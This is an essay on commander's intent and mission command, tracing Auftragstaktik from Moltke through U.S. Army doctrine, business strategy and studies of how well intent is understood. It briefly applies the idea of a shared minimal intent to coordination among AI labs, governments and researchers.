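# Fixed intent with adaptive execution: from mission command to north-star goals for advanced AI

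## Fixing the purpose and leaving the route open

Some organizations fix the purpose of an effort and leave the means to the people who carry it out. Armies do this with commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for. Companies do it with a north-star goal, one lasting aim that guides many separate decisions. Governments have tried something similar with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the Paris Agreement's temperature target. In each case, the people who choose the goal cannot foresee every obstacle, and the people who run into one may not have time to ask what to do.

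Suppose a colonel sends a company of about a hundred soldiers to hold a bridge so that a retreating column of trucks can cross. The company arrives at dawn and finds that the bridge has collapsed into the river. The column is six hours away, and the company cannot reach the colonel by radio.

What happens next depends on how the colonel worded the order. Suppose it was detailed: occupy the near bank by six, put the machine guns on the two approach roads, hold until noon. The company can still obey every line, but it will spend the morning guarding rubble. Or the captain can send a runner back and wait for new instructions, which may take most of the six hours. Suppose instead that the colonel sent the company to the river with no order at all. The captain is now free to do something useful, but does not know that a column is coming. A company alone at a river might reasonably dig in on high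 ground, pull back, or sink the local ferry to deny it to the enemy, but sinking the ferry would strand the trucks.

Now suppose the colonel's order was to hold the bridge so that the column could cross before dark. The captain can see that the bridge was only a means of getting the column across, so the company looks for a ford or a ferry, guards that instead, and sends someone up the road to redirect the trucks. The captain also knows that the company has no reason to stay once the last truck is across, whatever the time.

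The "in order to" form comes from U.S. Marine Corps doctrine. *Warfighting* gives the example of a unit told to control a bridge "in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river". Marines practise acting on this kind of intent in *The Commander's Intent*, a Marine Corps Gazette decision exercise in which a platoon comes under fire about 700 metres short of its river crossing. The stated intent is to secure a bridge for a larger force moving north, and readers have three minutes to issue new orders.

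The invented example favors the third order because it assumes a competent captain, a usable ford and a purpose that is still worth serving. It also involves only one company. If two companies each looked for a crossing and picked different ones, the column would need to know which to use, and the colonel would have to settle that in advance. The Marine Corps allows for this by having the senior officer prescribe method, but only as far as coordination requires.

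### Intent, end state, task, constraint and discretion

The intent is a short statement of an effort's purpose and intended result, and it still applies when the plan fails. Under the definition in *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, subordinates should be able to act on the intent "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

Militaries disagree about how much a commander's intent should include. One definition in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper that compares command principles across Western militaries, includes method as well as purpose and end state. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* limits intent to the purpose and an idea of the end state, and treats method as separate guidance. The narrower definition is more useful in the river example, because an intent that included the bridge would have failed along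 with the bridge.

The end state is the conditions that should hold once the effort has succeeded, such as every truck being on the far bank and the enemy still being on the near one. An observer can check an end state by looking, but needs more judgement to tell whether an action serves a purpose.

The task in the colonel's order to the company is to hold the bridge. The U.S. Marine Corps describes the task as the "what" of a mission, sometimes with a time and a place, and the intent as the "why". The intent takes precedence because events can make a task obsolete while the reason for it lasts.

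A constraint is something that those carrying out the intent must or must not do, whatever route they choose. The colonel might have told the company to report every two hours, or to keep off the far bank. Military planners often use separate terms for these two kinds of requirement. In the Estonian termbase Sõnaveeb, a constraint is a higher command's requirement that dictates an action, and a restraint is one that prohibits an action. Here, "constraint" covers both. Constraints are easier to check than purposes, but they give no direction, so a captain could respect every one of them and still lose the column.

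Discretion covers the choices left to the subordinate, which in this example are which crossing to use, how to guard it and whom to send to meet the trucks. The U.S. Army treats the commander's intent as both a guide to these choices and a limit on them, so a subordinate may improvise only in ways that serve the intent.

The more general the purpose the colonel states, the more discretion the captain has. "So that the column can cross" permits a ford. "So that the column escapes" would also permit sending the trucks north along the near bank without crossing, and "so that the army survives" might permit abandoning the trucks. A more general purpose still applies after more surprises, but it also rules out less, and a captain who has only the most general version is not much better off than one with no order. The Marine Corps addresses this partly through its doctrine that subordinates should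 understand the intent at least two levels up, so that they keep both the immediate and the distant purpose in mind.

### Between a full plan and case-by-case adaptation

*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) describes the same choice in companies as a continuum. It runs from deliberate strategy, which an organization carries out as intended, to emergent strategy, a pattern that forms from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. Of the eight types along the continuum, the closest to an order with a stated purpose is the "umbrella" strategy, in which senior managers set broad guidelines and leave others to act within them.

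Most large companies do some version of this, according to *Intended and Realized Strategies*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter. Headquarters issues a mission statement, business principles, performance targets and capital budgets, and each unit's managers adjust and experiment within them. Budgets and targets constrain those managers more than the colonel's one sentence constrains the captain, so these companies are closer to the planned end of the spectrum.

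Under uncertainty, a full plan can't account for what its author learns too late. The U.S. Army gives ordinary reasons why events depart from a plan: the enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or a unit uses up supplies faster than forecast. A plan also depends on one person to revise it, and no one person can keep up with the number of decisions in combat. These problems grow as a plan extends further into the future, so the U.S. Marine Corps advises commanders to plan distant events less precisely.

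Case-by-case adaptation copes well with surprises, but Mind Tools, a management training site, says in its summary of Mintzberg that this approach gives up any management control. In the river example, the captain's sensible local choice could wreck an effort the captain had never heard of. No one could have judged afterwards whether the company had succeeded, either, because nobody had stated what it was there to achieve.

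The hybrid has drawbacks too. Marine doctrine acknowledges that a centralized system needs, in theory, only one competent person, while a decentralized one needs sound judgement at every level. The hybrid also doesn't suit some work. The U.S. Army keeps tighter control where many units must act in close sequence, such as in a river crossing. Mind Tools also reports Mintzberg's opinion that organizations combining control with flexibility produce some of the most successful strategies. That may be right, but establishing it requires evidence of how people act when given a purpose and the freedom to choose how to pursue it, which a classification of strategies cannot provide.

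### The working parts

Any arrangement that fixes an intent and leaves the route open needs seven parts, so a well-phrased sentence is not enough. The colonel's army supplies all seven so routinely that they are easy to miss.

- A statement. It has to be short enough for people to remember under pressure. The U.S. Army's rule of thumb is that anything beyond a brief paragraph is probably too long.
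- Transmission. The captain must have understood what the colonel meant, which is more than having received the words. Army commanders deliver their intent in person when they can, so that subordinates can ask about it on the spot.
- A division of choices. Both sides need to know which decisions the colonel has kept and which now belong to the captain. Without that, a cautious captain asks about everything and a bold one commits the colonel to things the colonel never agreed to.
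- A measure. Someone has to be able to tell whether the effort is getting closer to its end state. Trucks across the river would be a good measure here. Hours spent holding the position would be a bad one, because the company could score well on it beside a ruined bridge.
- A review. At some point a person compares what has happened with what the statement was for. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the outcome, and the Army expects them to keep checking.
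- A way to change the statement. If the column surrenders or turns south, the company is holding a crossing for nobody. Yet if the captain may rewrite the purpose whenever it becomes inconvenient, the colonel has not fixed anything.
- Someone with standing to issue it. The captain acts on this purpose because it comes from an officer who assigned the mission, controls the supplies and will answer for the result.

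The parts can fail separately. An organization may have a memorable statement but no measure, or a careful measure that no longer matches the purpose.

### The transition to advanced AI

Nobody has yet assembled these parts for the transition to advanced AI, the case that makes them worth examining closely. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, from the small research nonprofit Forethought, is about "the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". Forethought is concerned that AI systems may soon be much more capable than humans, and that rapid technological progress would quickly follow. The transition need not be one event. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* considers faster economic growth and advanced robotics as well as an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The order matters because earlier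 changes could make the world very different by the time the hardest problems arrive. A detailed plan written today could fail by then, as the colonel's timetable did when the bridge had fallen.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, says that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until, among other conditions, there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe. In the terms of the river example, the companies have named a desired result and the signatories have proposed a constraint, but neither side has offered a purpose that the other has accepted.

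Many company documents refer to a lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. The report uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable AI systems that can do many kinds of task. The companies that develop the most capable models are called frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop competing models.

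Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues use the word for a property of the system, its tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that whose intentions count depends on the context. Alignment is easy to confuse with a shared intent, which would be a purpose that people and organizations hold in common rather than one they give to a machine. The two can overlap, since several labs could share the goal of building aligned systems and still disagree about which research will produce them.

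No single body decides how the transition goes. Labs choose what to train and when to release it, governments choose what to permit or fund, and researchers choose which problems to work on. Bengio and colleagues conclude that choices by developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape the technology's course, and that its effects also depend on where people deploy it and how others respond. They report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

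Separate choices like these can go wrong in two ways that need different remedies. The first is what Bengio and colleagues call miscoordination, in which actors share a goal but fail to align their behaviour, like two companies of soldiers preparing different crossings. A clear common purpose might help there. The second is a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes each actor to cut safety precautions for an advantage. The colonel's army has no equivalent, since its companies gain nothing by beating each other to the river. It is much less obvious that a statement of purpose would change anyone's behaviour in such a race.

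A minimal intent is the least that parties with different wider aims would need to agree on for their separate choices to serve a common purpose. It is an open question whether labs, states and researchers could agree on one for the transition to advanced AI while each keeps its own route, as the captain kept the choice of crossing. They would need wording that rivals can accept and that still rules out some actions. They would also need the other six working parts, including an issuer, and no one has authority over all these parties.

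## How an order by intent works in mission command

In mission command, a military commander states the intent of an order and leaves the method to subordinates. The colonel who sent a company to hold a bridge so that a column could cross was using it. The name loosely translates the German *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics". *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article by the historian David Stahel in the Australian Army Journal, describes it as a method of leadership more than a tactic.

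### The record and the legend

The usual history of mission command begins with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst and other reformers then rebuilt the Prussian army, and its officers learned to rely on their own judgement. The U.S. Army's version, in ADP 6-0, misdates the battle to 1809. The historian Robert Citino instead traces an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945.

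Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote what Stahel considers the first truly scholarly study of Auftragstaktik, traces its origins to an order of December 1858. The reforms after Jena had encouraged new thinking but did not directly produce it. The order came from Prince William, then regent of Prussia, who wanted his generals to stop superiors from intervening too early in their subordinates' work. He thought interference took the enjoyment out of military service and kept officers from learning independence.

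Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, worked out what this meant for writing orders. After Prussia beat Austria at Königgrätz in 1866, his report to the king criticized both the lack of direction from above and the independent actions of lower commanders. The military historian and business consultant Stephen Bungay writes in *Strategy as Intent* (2011) that officers acting alone had got into difficulties and lost men unnecessarily.

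In his 1869 guidance for the commanders of large units, Moltke asked senior officers to order no more than was strictly necessary and to plan no further than they could foresee. The higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding whatever detail it needed. In Bungay's translation, an order "should contain all, but also only, what subordinates cannot determine for themselves". Subordinates also had to understand an order's purpose, so that they could keep pursuing it when they could no longer follow the order itself.

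When Moltke died in 1891, German officers were still arguing about how much independence to give junior officers. The word *Auftragstaktik* first appeared in German military publications in the 1890s. Opponents of the idea, the so-called normal-tacticians, thought that an infantry attack against modern firepower was too complicated to leave to the judgement of many junior officers, and wanted the whole army to train in the same standard formations. They also worried that officers with so much freedom would stop obeying orders. The army sided with independence in its field manual of 1888, and did so again in its drill regulations of 1906, after studying the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

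The worry about obedience had some basis. Marco Sigg's 2014 study of German practice up to 1945 found little independent action at the lower levels of three divisions in the Second World War. Radio and the habit of leading from the front let superiors direct their subordinates closely. A German training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 percent. Sigg's three divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so units on the attack may have behaved differently. Sigg found the opposite problem among senior commanders, who insisted on freedom of action even when they were contradicting the intent of their orders. Stahel notes that some justified this by pointing to their orders "to destroy the enemy", an intent so general that it ruled out very little.

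Stahel concludes that German Auftragstaktik never had a golden age. None of the three major German studies has an English translation, which may help explain why the legend has lasted.

Some of the armies that had defeated Germany later studied its methods, and in 2011 Bungay described mission command as official NATO doctrine. The idea was already somewhat familiar to the U.S. Army, whose 1905 field regulations advised that an order should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means".

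### Writing the order

The U.S. Army's current procedure is in the edition of ADP 6-0 released in August 2019, as Stenson and Crisco reported in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (2019). The previous edition (2012) used "mission command" for a philosophy, a group of staff functions and a supporting system, and officers formed different expectations about when to apply it. The Army now uses the term only for its approach to command and has brought back "command and control" for the wider activity.

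The 2019 edition still appears to be in force in December 2026, although the office responsible for it has closed. The Army shut its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026 and moved the staff and responsibilities to its Combined Arms Command (Stenson, 2026, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*). The commanding general said at the inactivation ceremony that the doctrine would persist.

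Under ADP 6-0, a commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose explains how the unit's operation serves the larger operation around it. The key tasks are the significant things the force as a whole must do, whichever unit does them. The end state covers the unit, the enemy, the terrain and nearby civilians. Commanders write the intent themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the Army quotes on the subject, always drafted the intention himself and left the rest of his operation orders to others.

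An intent that includes key tasks can fail if one of those tasks becomes impossible. The Army therefore has commanders give a purpose for each key task, so that a subordinate who can't perform one can look for another way to get the same result.

The intent then goes into a mission order, which the Army treats as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of order. The order covers the mission, the units taking part, the intent, the general concept of the operation, each unit's tasks and the minimum instructions needed for coordination. It leaves out how to do each task and anything that is already standard procedure. The commander also has to provide the means, which the Army lists as information, forces, materiel and time, because without enough of them the order only passes the problem to a subordinate.

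The order also sets limits. Some are marks on a map, such as checkpoints and phase lines, which neighbouring units use to keep track of one another. Others are decisions that the commander keeps, which the Army expects commanders to identify when they delegate the rest.

Like the Marine Corps, the Army expects subordinates to know the intent of the commander two levels up. It also expects commanders to make their own intent easy for soldiers two levels down to remember.

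### The back-brief

In a back-brief, subordinates tell their superior how they understood the intent and plan to meet it. In Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, a former U.S. battalion commander describes the back-brief as one of three linked techniques for delivering a mission and checking that people have understood it. The other two are the commander's intent and a confirmation brief.

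The U.S. Army prints an exchange of letters from the American Civil War that shows what a back-brief can reveal, though the Army doesn't use that term there. In April 1864 General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to General William T. Sherman that he wanted all parts of the army to work together. Sherman's part was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant told Sherman he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked for his plan as soon as possible.

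Sherman replied six days after the date of Grant's letter. He restated both aims and added that, because the plan was to work together, he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. This let Grant check Sherman's reasoning, whereas a reply that simply repeated the order would have shown only that the letter had arrived.

The same exchange lets a superior notice when two subordinates' plans conflict. Moltke wanted each level of command to add detail to an order as it passed down, and in a back-brief subordinates report that detail to their superior before anyone acts on it.

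### When a subordinate may depart from the task

The U.S. Army calls the next step disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realize that the orders no longer suit the situation. The enemy may have done something unexpected, a more serious threat may have appeared, or there may be an opportunity better than anything in the plan. The Army then requires subordinates to use their initiative, rather than just permitting it.

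Before departing from an order, subordinates should consider whether the action would further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If there is time, they report the new situation and recommend a course of action, because the commander may know how it would affect other units. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to disappear, they must depart from the order. When subordinates are in doubt, the Army prefers that they act, as long as they stay within the intent. They report what happened when they can.

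This preference for action is old. The German army also considered passivity worse than a wrong decision, and under a 1941 U.S. manual, inaction risked more severe censure than an error of judgement. The rule suits battles in which hesitation usually does harm and mistakes are usually recoverable. It is harder to defend when one mistake could be irreversible, and a commander then has more reason to make the decision personally than to delegate it.

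### The seven principles

The Army names seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The intent gives subordinates a direction and a limit. Mission orders give them tasks and resources without prescribing the method, and disciplined initiative requires them to act when the task stops making sense. The other four principles describe the people and relationships that make this work.

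Subordinates' competence determines how much a commander can safely delegate to them. Commanders are supposed to keep assessing that competence and to build it through repeated, realistic training in which subordinates can make mistakes while the consequences are small.

Mission command requires mutual trust. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgement has been sound in the past, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to support them afterwards. Commanders of neighbouring units also need to trust one another, because each may have to adjust to a decision that another made without asking.

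Shared understanding comes from common training, doctrine and professional language, and from talking through the particular operation. It lets units that have just met work together. The Army doesn't expect everyone to favour the same solution, and considers agreement on the outcome more important than agreement on the method. It also warns that shared understanding is perishable, so a good briefing may not be enough a few days later.

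Risk acceptance depends mostly on the commander. If a commander punishes honest mistakes, subordinates will soon ask permission for everything. The Army distinguishes accepting a risk from gambling, which means risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

### How tightly to hold control

Under mission command, the Army tells commanders to allow the most freedom compatible with an acceptable level of risk, and to keep adjusting that freedom. They begin with a standard checklist of the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops and support available, time, and civil considerations.

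ADP 6-0 adds ten more factors. Four concern the operation: the enemy's disposition and capabilities, how closely units must synchronize, the constraints higher headquarters has imposed, and the level of risk. Two more are the rules of engagement and the amount of legal and ethical ambiguity. The last four concern the unit: its cohesion, training, trust, and shared understanding. The Army gives no formula for combining the factors and treats the choice as part of the art of command.

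The right amount of control can change within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the fighting on the ground afterwards needs a less detailed plan. A pursuit leaves still more room for initiative. The Army also expects commanders to anticipate poor communications and adjust their control in advance.

The Army uses the German advance on France in May 1940 as a cautionary example. Some commanders disregarded their assigned routes through the Ardennes forest, where large columns had to share a few roads. On the second morning, General von Kleist blamed the resulting problems on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if matters got worse. Once the troops were fighting to cross the Meuse, however, the German army needed those same leaders to improvise.

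### One intent through a change of situation

Suppose the colonel in the river example writes the order in the U.S. Army's form, and that this time the bridge is standing. The intent might read:

> The purpose is to get the truck column over the river before dark, so that the division has fuel to hold the far bank tomorrow. The key tasks are to keep one crossing fit for trucks, so that the column does not have to stop in the open, and to delay any enemy force that could reach the crossing, so that the trucks have time to use it. In the end state, the trucks and the company are on the far bank, the enemy is on the near bank and cannot bring vehicles over, and the civilians in the village by the bridge are out of danger.

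The company's task is to guard the two roads leading to the bridge. The colonel gives the company a squad of engineers with explosives, but keeps the authority to decide whether to destroy the bridge.

By two in the afternoon, half the trucks are across. A scout reports enemy tanks an hour from the bridge. The last trucks are ninety minutes away, so the tanks will arrive first if the company stays where it is. The captain tries the radio, gets no answer, and sends a platoon forward to block the tanks' road with felled trees.

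This departs from the task but serves the second key task. As far as the captain knows, no friendly unit is using that road, so the risk to the wider operation seems small. The captain also sends a messenger to tell the colonel. So far the order has worked as the Army hopes.

The roadblock delays the tanks by only twenty minutes, so they are still ten minutes ahead of the last trucks. The parts of the intent now conflict, because waiting for the trucks serves the immediate purpose but could give the enemy the bridge. The higher purpose is to hold the far bank, which is why the division wants the fuel, and the fuel will be of little use if enemy tanks are already across. On that reasoning, the captain should turn the remaining trucks away and blow up the bridge.

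But the colonel reserved that decision, and the captain does not know why. It may have been ordinary caution, or a second column may be an hour behind the first with no other way over. The duty to act when communications fail now conflicts with the duty to respect a reserved decision, and the captain cannot work out the colonel's reason through good judgement.

One more sentence would have prevented this: "Leave the bridge standing for a second column, unless enemy vehicles are about to take it." The Army asks commanders to state the purpose of each key task. The captain's problem suggests they should do the same for limits, at least those that could still apply when nobody can reach the person who set them.

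### Bungay's three gaps

Bungay brought this procedure to business in *The Art of Action* (2011). He begins with friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the difficulties that make simple things hard in war, and divides its effects into three gaps. The Royal Air Force officer Neville Parton, in a review also titled *The Art of Action*, defines the knowledge gap as the difference between what people would like to know and what they know. The alignment gap is between what leaders want people to do and what those people do. The effects gap is between what people expect their actions to achieve and what the actions achieve.

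According to *Closing Implementation Gaps* in strategy+business, managers tend to respond to all three gaps by asking for more information and issuing more instructions. Parton says this typically leads to more central control, more metrics and eventually paralysis. Bungay's remedy for the knowledge gap is to limit direction to the essential intent. For the alignment gap, each level works out what it will do to achieve that intent and briefs it back. For the effects gap, people adjust their actions as they see the results.

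Bungay credits Moltke with the reasoning behind this. He argues that the better people agree on what to achieve and why, the more freedom a leader can give them over how. Bungay therefore treats alignment and autonomy as separate, whereas many managers would assume that more of one means less of the other. The senior German commanders Sigg describes had plenty of autonomy, and some used it against the intent, which shows how much depends on the agreement.

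A business intent therefore has to help people make trade-offs, which is Bungay's test for it. A list of desirable results isn't enough. For example, a salesperson with targets of 5 percent growth and a 15 percent margin can't tell from them whether to take a large order that would bring 6 percent growth at a 12 percent margin. One technology company's chief executive dealt with a similar conflict by telling all staff that, for now, a new technology platform took priority over revenue growth. When a country manager later asked to borrow engineers from the platform project, the manager there could refuse in a five-minute phone call.

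Bungay (2011), in *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy*, illustrates the whole procedure with a fictional manager, Joe, whose team is setting up a product development centre in Asia. The team first defines its purpose as building a "world-class" facility, a goal that would suit almost any company. After working out what the two levels above them want, they settle on delivering critical products faster, so that the sales force can stop the loss of market share by the end of the year. They then notice that nobody has decided which of more than 250 products are critical. Joe assigns that job and three others, marks faster development as the main effort, and gives the managers until the end of the following week to explain how they will proceed.

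None of this tests whether the method improves results. Joe is a composite from Bungay's consulting and teaching, and the technology company is a single anecdote. Bungay also cites a survey of 125,000 managers, most of whom disagreed that their companies quickly turned important decisions into action. That suggests the problem is common, but it is little evidence that the method solves it.

Unlike the captain, Joe has a bonus that depends partly on how many new products his team delivers. He could earn that part by finishing the easy ones and leaving the critical ones until later. He promises to renegotiate the team's targets and to assess people on the tasks they have agreed to, but he has to persuade his own superiors to change what they reward. A military commander has legal authority to enforce orders, which the U.S. Army considers a key difference between commanders and other managers.

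## Whether commander's intent is understood and followed

Legal authority lets a commander punish disobedience, but it can't stop a subordinate from misunderstanding an order and carrying it out wrongly in good faith. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught behavioural science at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, reported one of the few attempts to measure how often that happens.

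### Thirty-two decisions

Shattuck studied four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff spent a week turning it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders. Only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the study was about intent.

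Each battalion then received two situation reports. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders first described how they expected each company commander to respond, then saw the actual responses and judged whether they matched.

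Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Shattuck also gives a stricter figure of 34 percent, which leaves out six of the 17. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected action by luck. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

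Discounting the lucky matches makes sense. The case for discounting the other three is weaker, because an order by intent is supposed to leave the method open. Including those three matches brings the total to 14 of 32, or 44 percent.

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, takes this objection further in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). The battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with the action they expected, without asking whether it served their intent in some other way. Some of the 15 mismatched responses may have served it. A colonel who expected the captain to find a ford might likewise have marked the use of a ferry as a mistake. The study therefore shows that superiors often failed to predict what their company commanders would do, but not how many of those commanders understood the intent. Failing to predict them is still a problem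 when a superior is planning other units' movements around the prediction.

The sample is also small. If the 32 responses were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 53 percent figure would run from about 36 to 69 percent. But each battalion commander judged eight of them, so they weren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### What separated the matches from the misses

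Company commanders whose responses matched their battalion commander's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement in the battalion order and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those whose responses didn't match generally didn't refer to the intent. One chose to move a company when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few refused to act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the larger objective at risk. Sometimes the two levels of command disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. Several of these are failures of skill or nerve, which a better-written intent would not have fixed.

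The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no link between that time and how well they matched. With only 16 people, though, a modest link would have been hard to detect.

All of them had also briefed their plans back, but the mismatches still occurred. A back-brief covers the plan, whereas the situation reports described events outside it. Shattuck proposes rehearsing such events. A battalion's executive officer writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or has succeeded early, but the intent still holds. The commander and each subordinate are recorded on video reasoning aloud about the reports, then watch the recordings together and discuss where their reasoning differed. Shattuck also wants commanders to explain routinely how they reach decisions, so that subordinates come to respond as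 the commander would. He calls this "imparting presence". Stewart accepts that it would help coordination but worries that it could suppress subordinates' creativity.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a similar exercise on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing invented scenarios with the team, asking "what if" questions and explaining which answers fitted the leader's intent. Afterwards, the subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to the leader's, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about that intent. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had formed some of the teams that day, so part of the gain may have come from teammates getting to know each other. The researchers measured the effect in the same session,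 so the study doesn't show whether it lasts or changes decisions in the field.

### What the statement says

Commanders don't always write the intent statements their doctrine asks for. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews a study by the decision researcher Gary Klein and colleagues of 35 intent statements from U.S. Army exercises. Only eight gave the higher-level purpose, while more than a third of the statements' overall content was about the plan. Klein thought the purpose might have been missing because the exercises didn't simulate the higher headquarters.

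Stewart suspects that some national armies treat intent as a boundary within which any solution will do, while others treat it as a guide to a particular solution. In a survey of 30 British and 30 American officers that Stewart cites, over 80 percent of the British officers rated the higher commander's intent as more important than their task or its stated purpose, compared with 40 percent of the Americans. Stewart calls this interpretation speculative, but the two parties to an intent would need to settle which meaning applies, because they can agree on the wording and still expect different things.

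Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, found a way to measure partial agreement. In a simulated law enforcement task, they compared how commanders and subordinates ranked the possible courses of action, using a rank correlation. A common version is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks given to each option. Suppose the colonel ranks four options for the captain: find a ford, find a ferry, repair the bridge, withdraw. A captain who swaps the first two options scores 0.8, and one who reverses the list scores −1. Shattuck's method could have counted both captains as misses.

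Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed specific actions with statements that gave the values for ranking actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, subordinates given the values agreed more with their commander. This fits Bungay's view that an intent should help people make trade-offs. However, agreement with the commander doesn't guarantee success, and the simulated police task in the study is quite different from a battle.

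In a later experiment, Hayne, Troup and Li gave teams in a gaming environment one of two intent statements (*Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, 2013). Teams worked together better when the statement expressed the goal authoritatively. How firmly a commander states a goal may therefore matter, as well as the goal itself.

Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley also describes a multinational exercise in which participants judged whether statements were true to the commander's intent. One analysis put their accuracy at 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Participants at sites in non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident, so they may not have known they had missed something. The teams closest to the commander did better mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests rejecting false statements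 takes a deeper understanding, because commanders tend to write down what they want but not what they want to avoid. Only five of Klein's 35 intent statements named an outcome to avoid.

### The German right wing in 1914

These experiments offer little evidence about subordinates who are powerful, far away and sure that they know better. Germany had several such commanders when it invaded France in August 1914. Three armies on its right wing were to sweep through Belgium and into the French flank. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, a nephew of the Moltke who had shaped Auftragstaktik, directed them from Koblenz and later Luxembourg. This was too far back for effective control, according to *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015). Moltke left much of the coordination to General Karl von Bülow, who led the Second Army and had authority over General Alexander von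 Kluck's First Army.

The arrangement soon failed. Bülow wanted to envelop the French Fifth Army while Kluck guarded his flank. Kluck, who saw Bülow as a competitor, wanted to attack the British with his full force. The second part of *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, an online history of the campaign, recounts that the Germans beat both opponents but that both escaped. Each plan was a plausible way to destroy the enemy, so that aim could not resolve the disagreement.

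Moltke restored Kluck's independence on 27 August. On 2 September he told Kluck to follow behind the Second Army and guard the flank that faced Paris. Kluck was already a day's march ahead of that army, so obeying would have meant halting for two days. He left one weak corps to watch Paris, kept pursuing the French, and did not tell headquarters until 4 September. A senior staff officer urged Moltke to consider dismissing Kluck, but Moltke refused, citing Auftragstaktik.

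That day Moltke changed the intent and ordered the First and Second Armies to turn and face Paris. His army commanders still thought they were one last effort from victory. The third part of *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik* argues that Moltke needed to explain such a reversal in person. Instead he sent a lieutenant colonel, whom Kluck did not meet. The French attacked from Paris on 5 September and struck the weak corps. Kluck moved two corps to meet the attack. This move opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between the two armies, and the British advanced into it. The Germans began to withdraw on 9 September.

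The French commander, Joseph Joffre, had a similar problem in August, when General Charles Lanrezac twice refused to counterattack. Joffre drove about 190 kilometres to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him, and Lanrezac attacked. At the same time, the German general Hermann von François was ignoring orders in East Prussia with better luck. Told to defend Königsberg, he attacked the Russians at the border without informing headquarters, won, and faced no consequences. His success suggests that Moltke's problem may not have been simply that he delegated too much.

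Sonnenberger notes that historical examples suggest people can judge a departure from orders only afterwards, by whether it worked. This weakens any lesson drawn from famous cases, because whether a departure looks like initiative or disobedience depends on its result. Sonnenberger also gives a reason that does not depend on the result: a single army operated independently in the east, while several armies in the west had to move together.

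In Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff describes German high command as shifting between delegation and micromanagement until 1918, so 1914 was not typical of the war either. Something close to Auftragstaktik lasted only a few months, from August 1916. By the end, General Erich Ludendorff was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. Boff thinks pretending to practise mission command did the army extra damage, because commanders never knew where their authority ended.

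### The case against maximum decentralization

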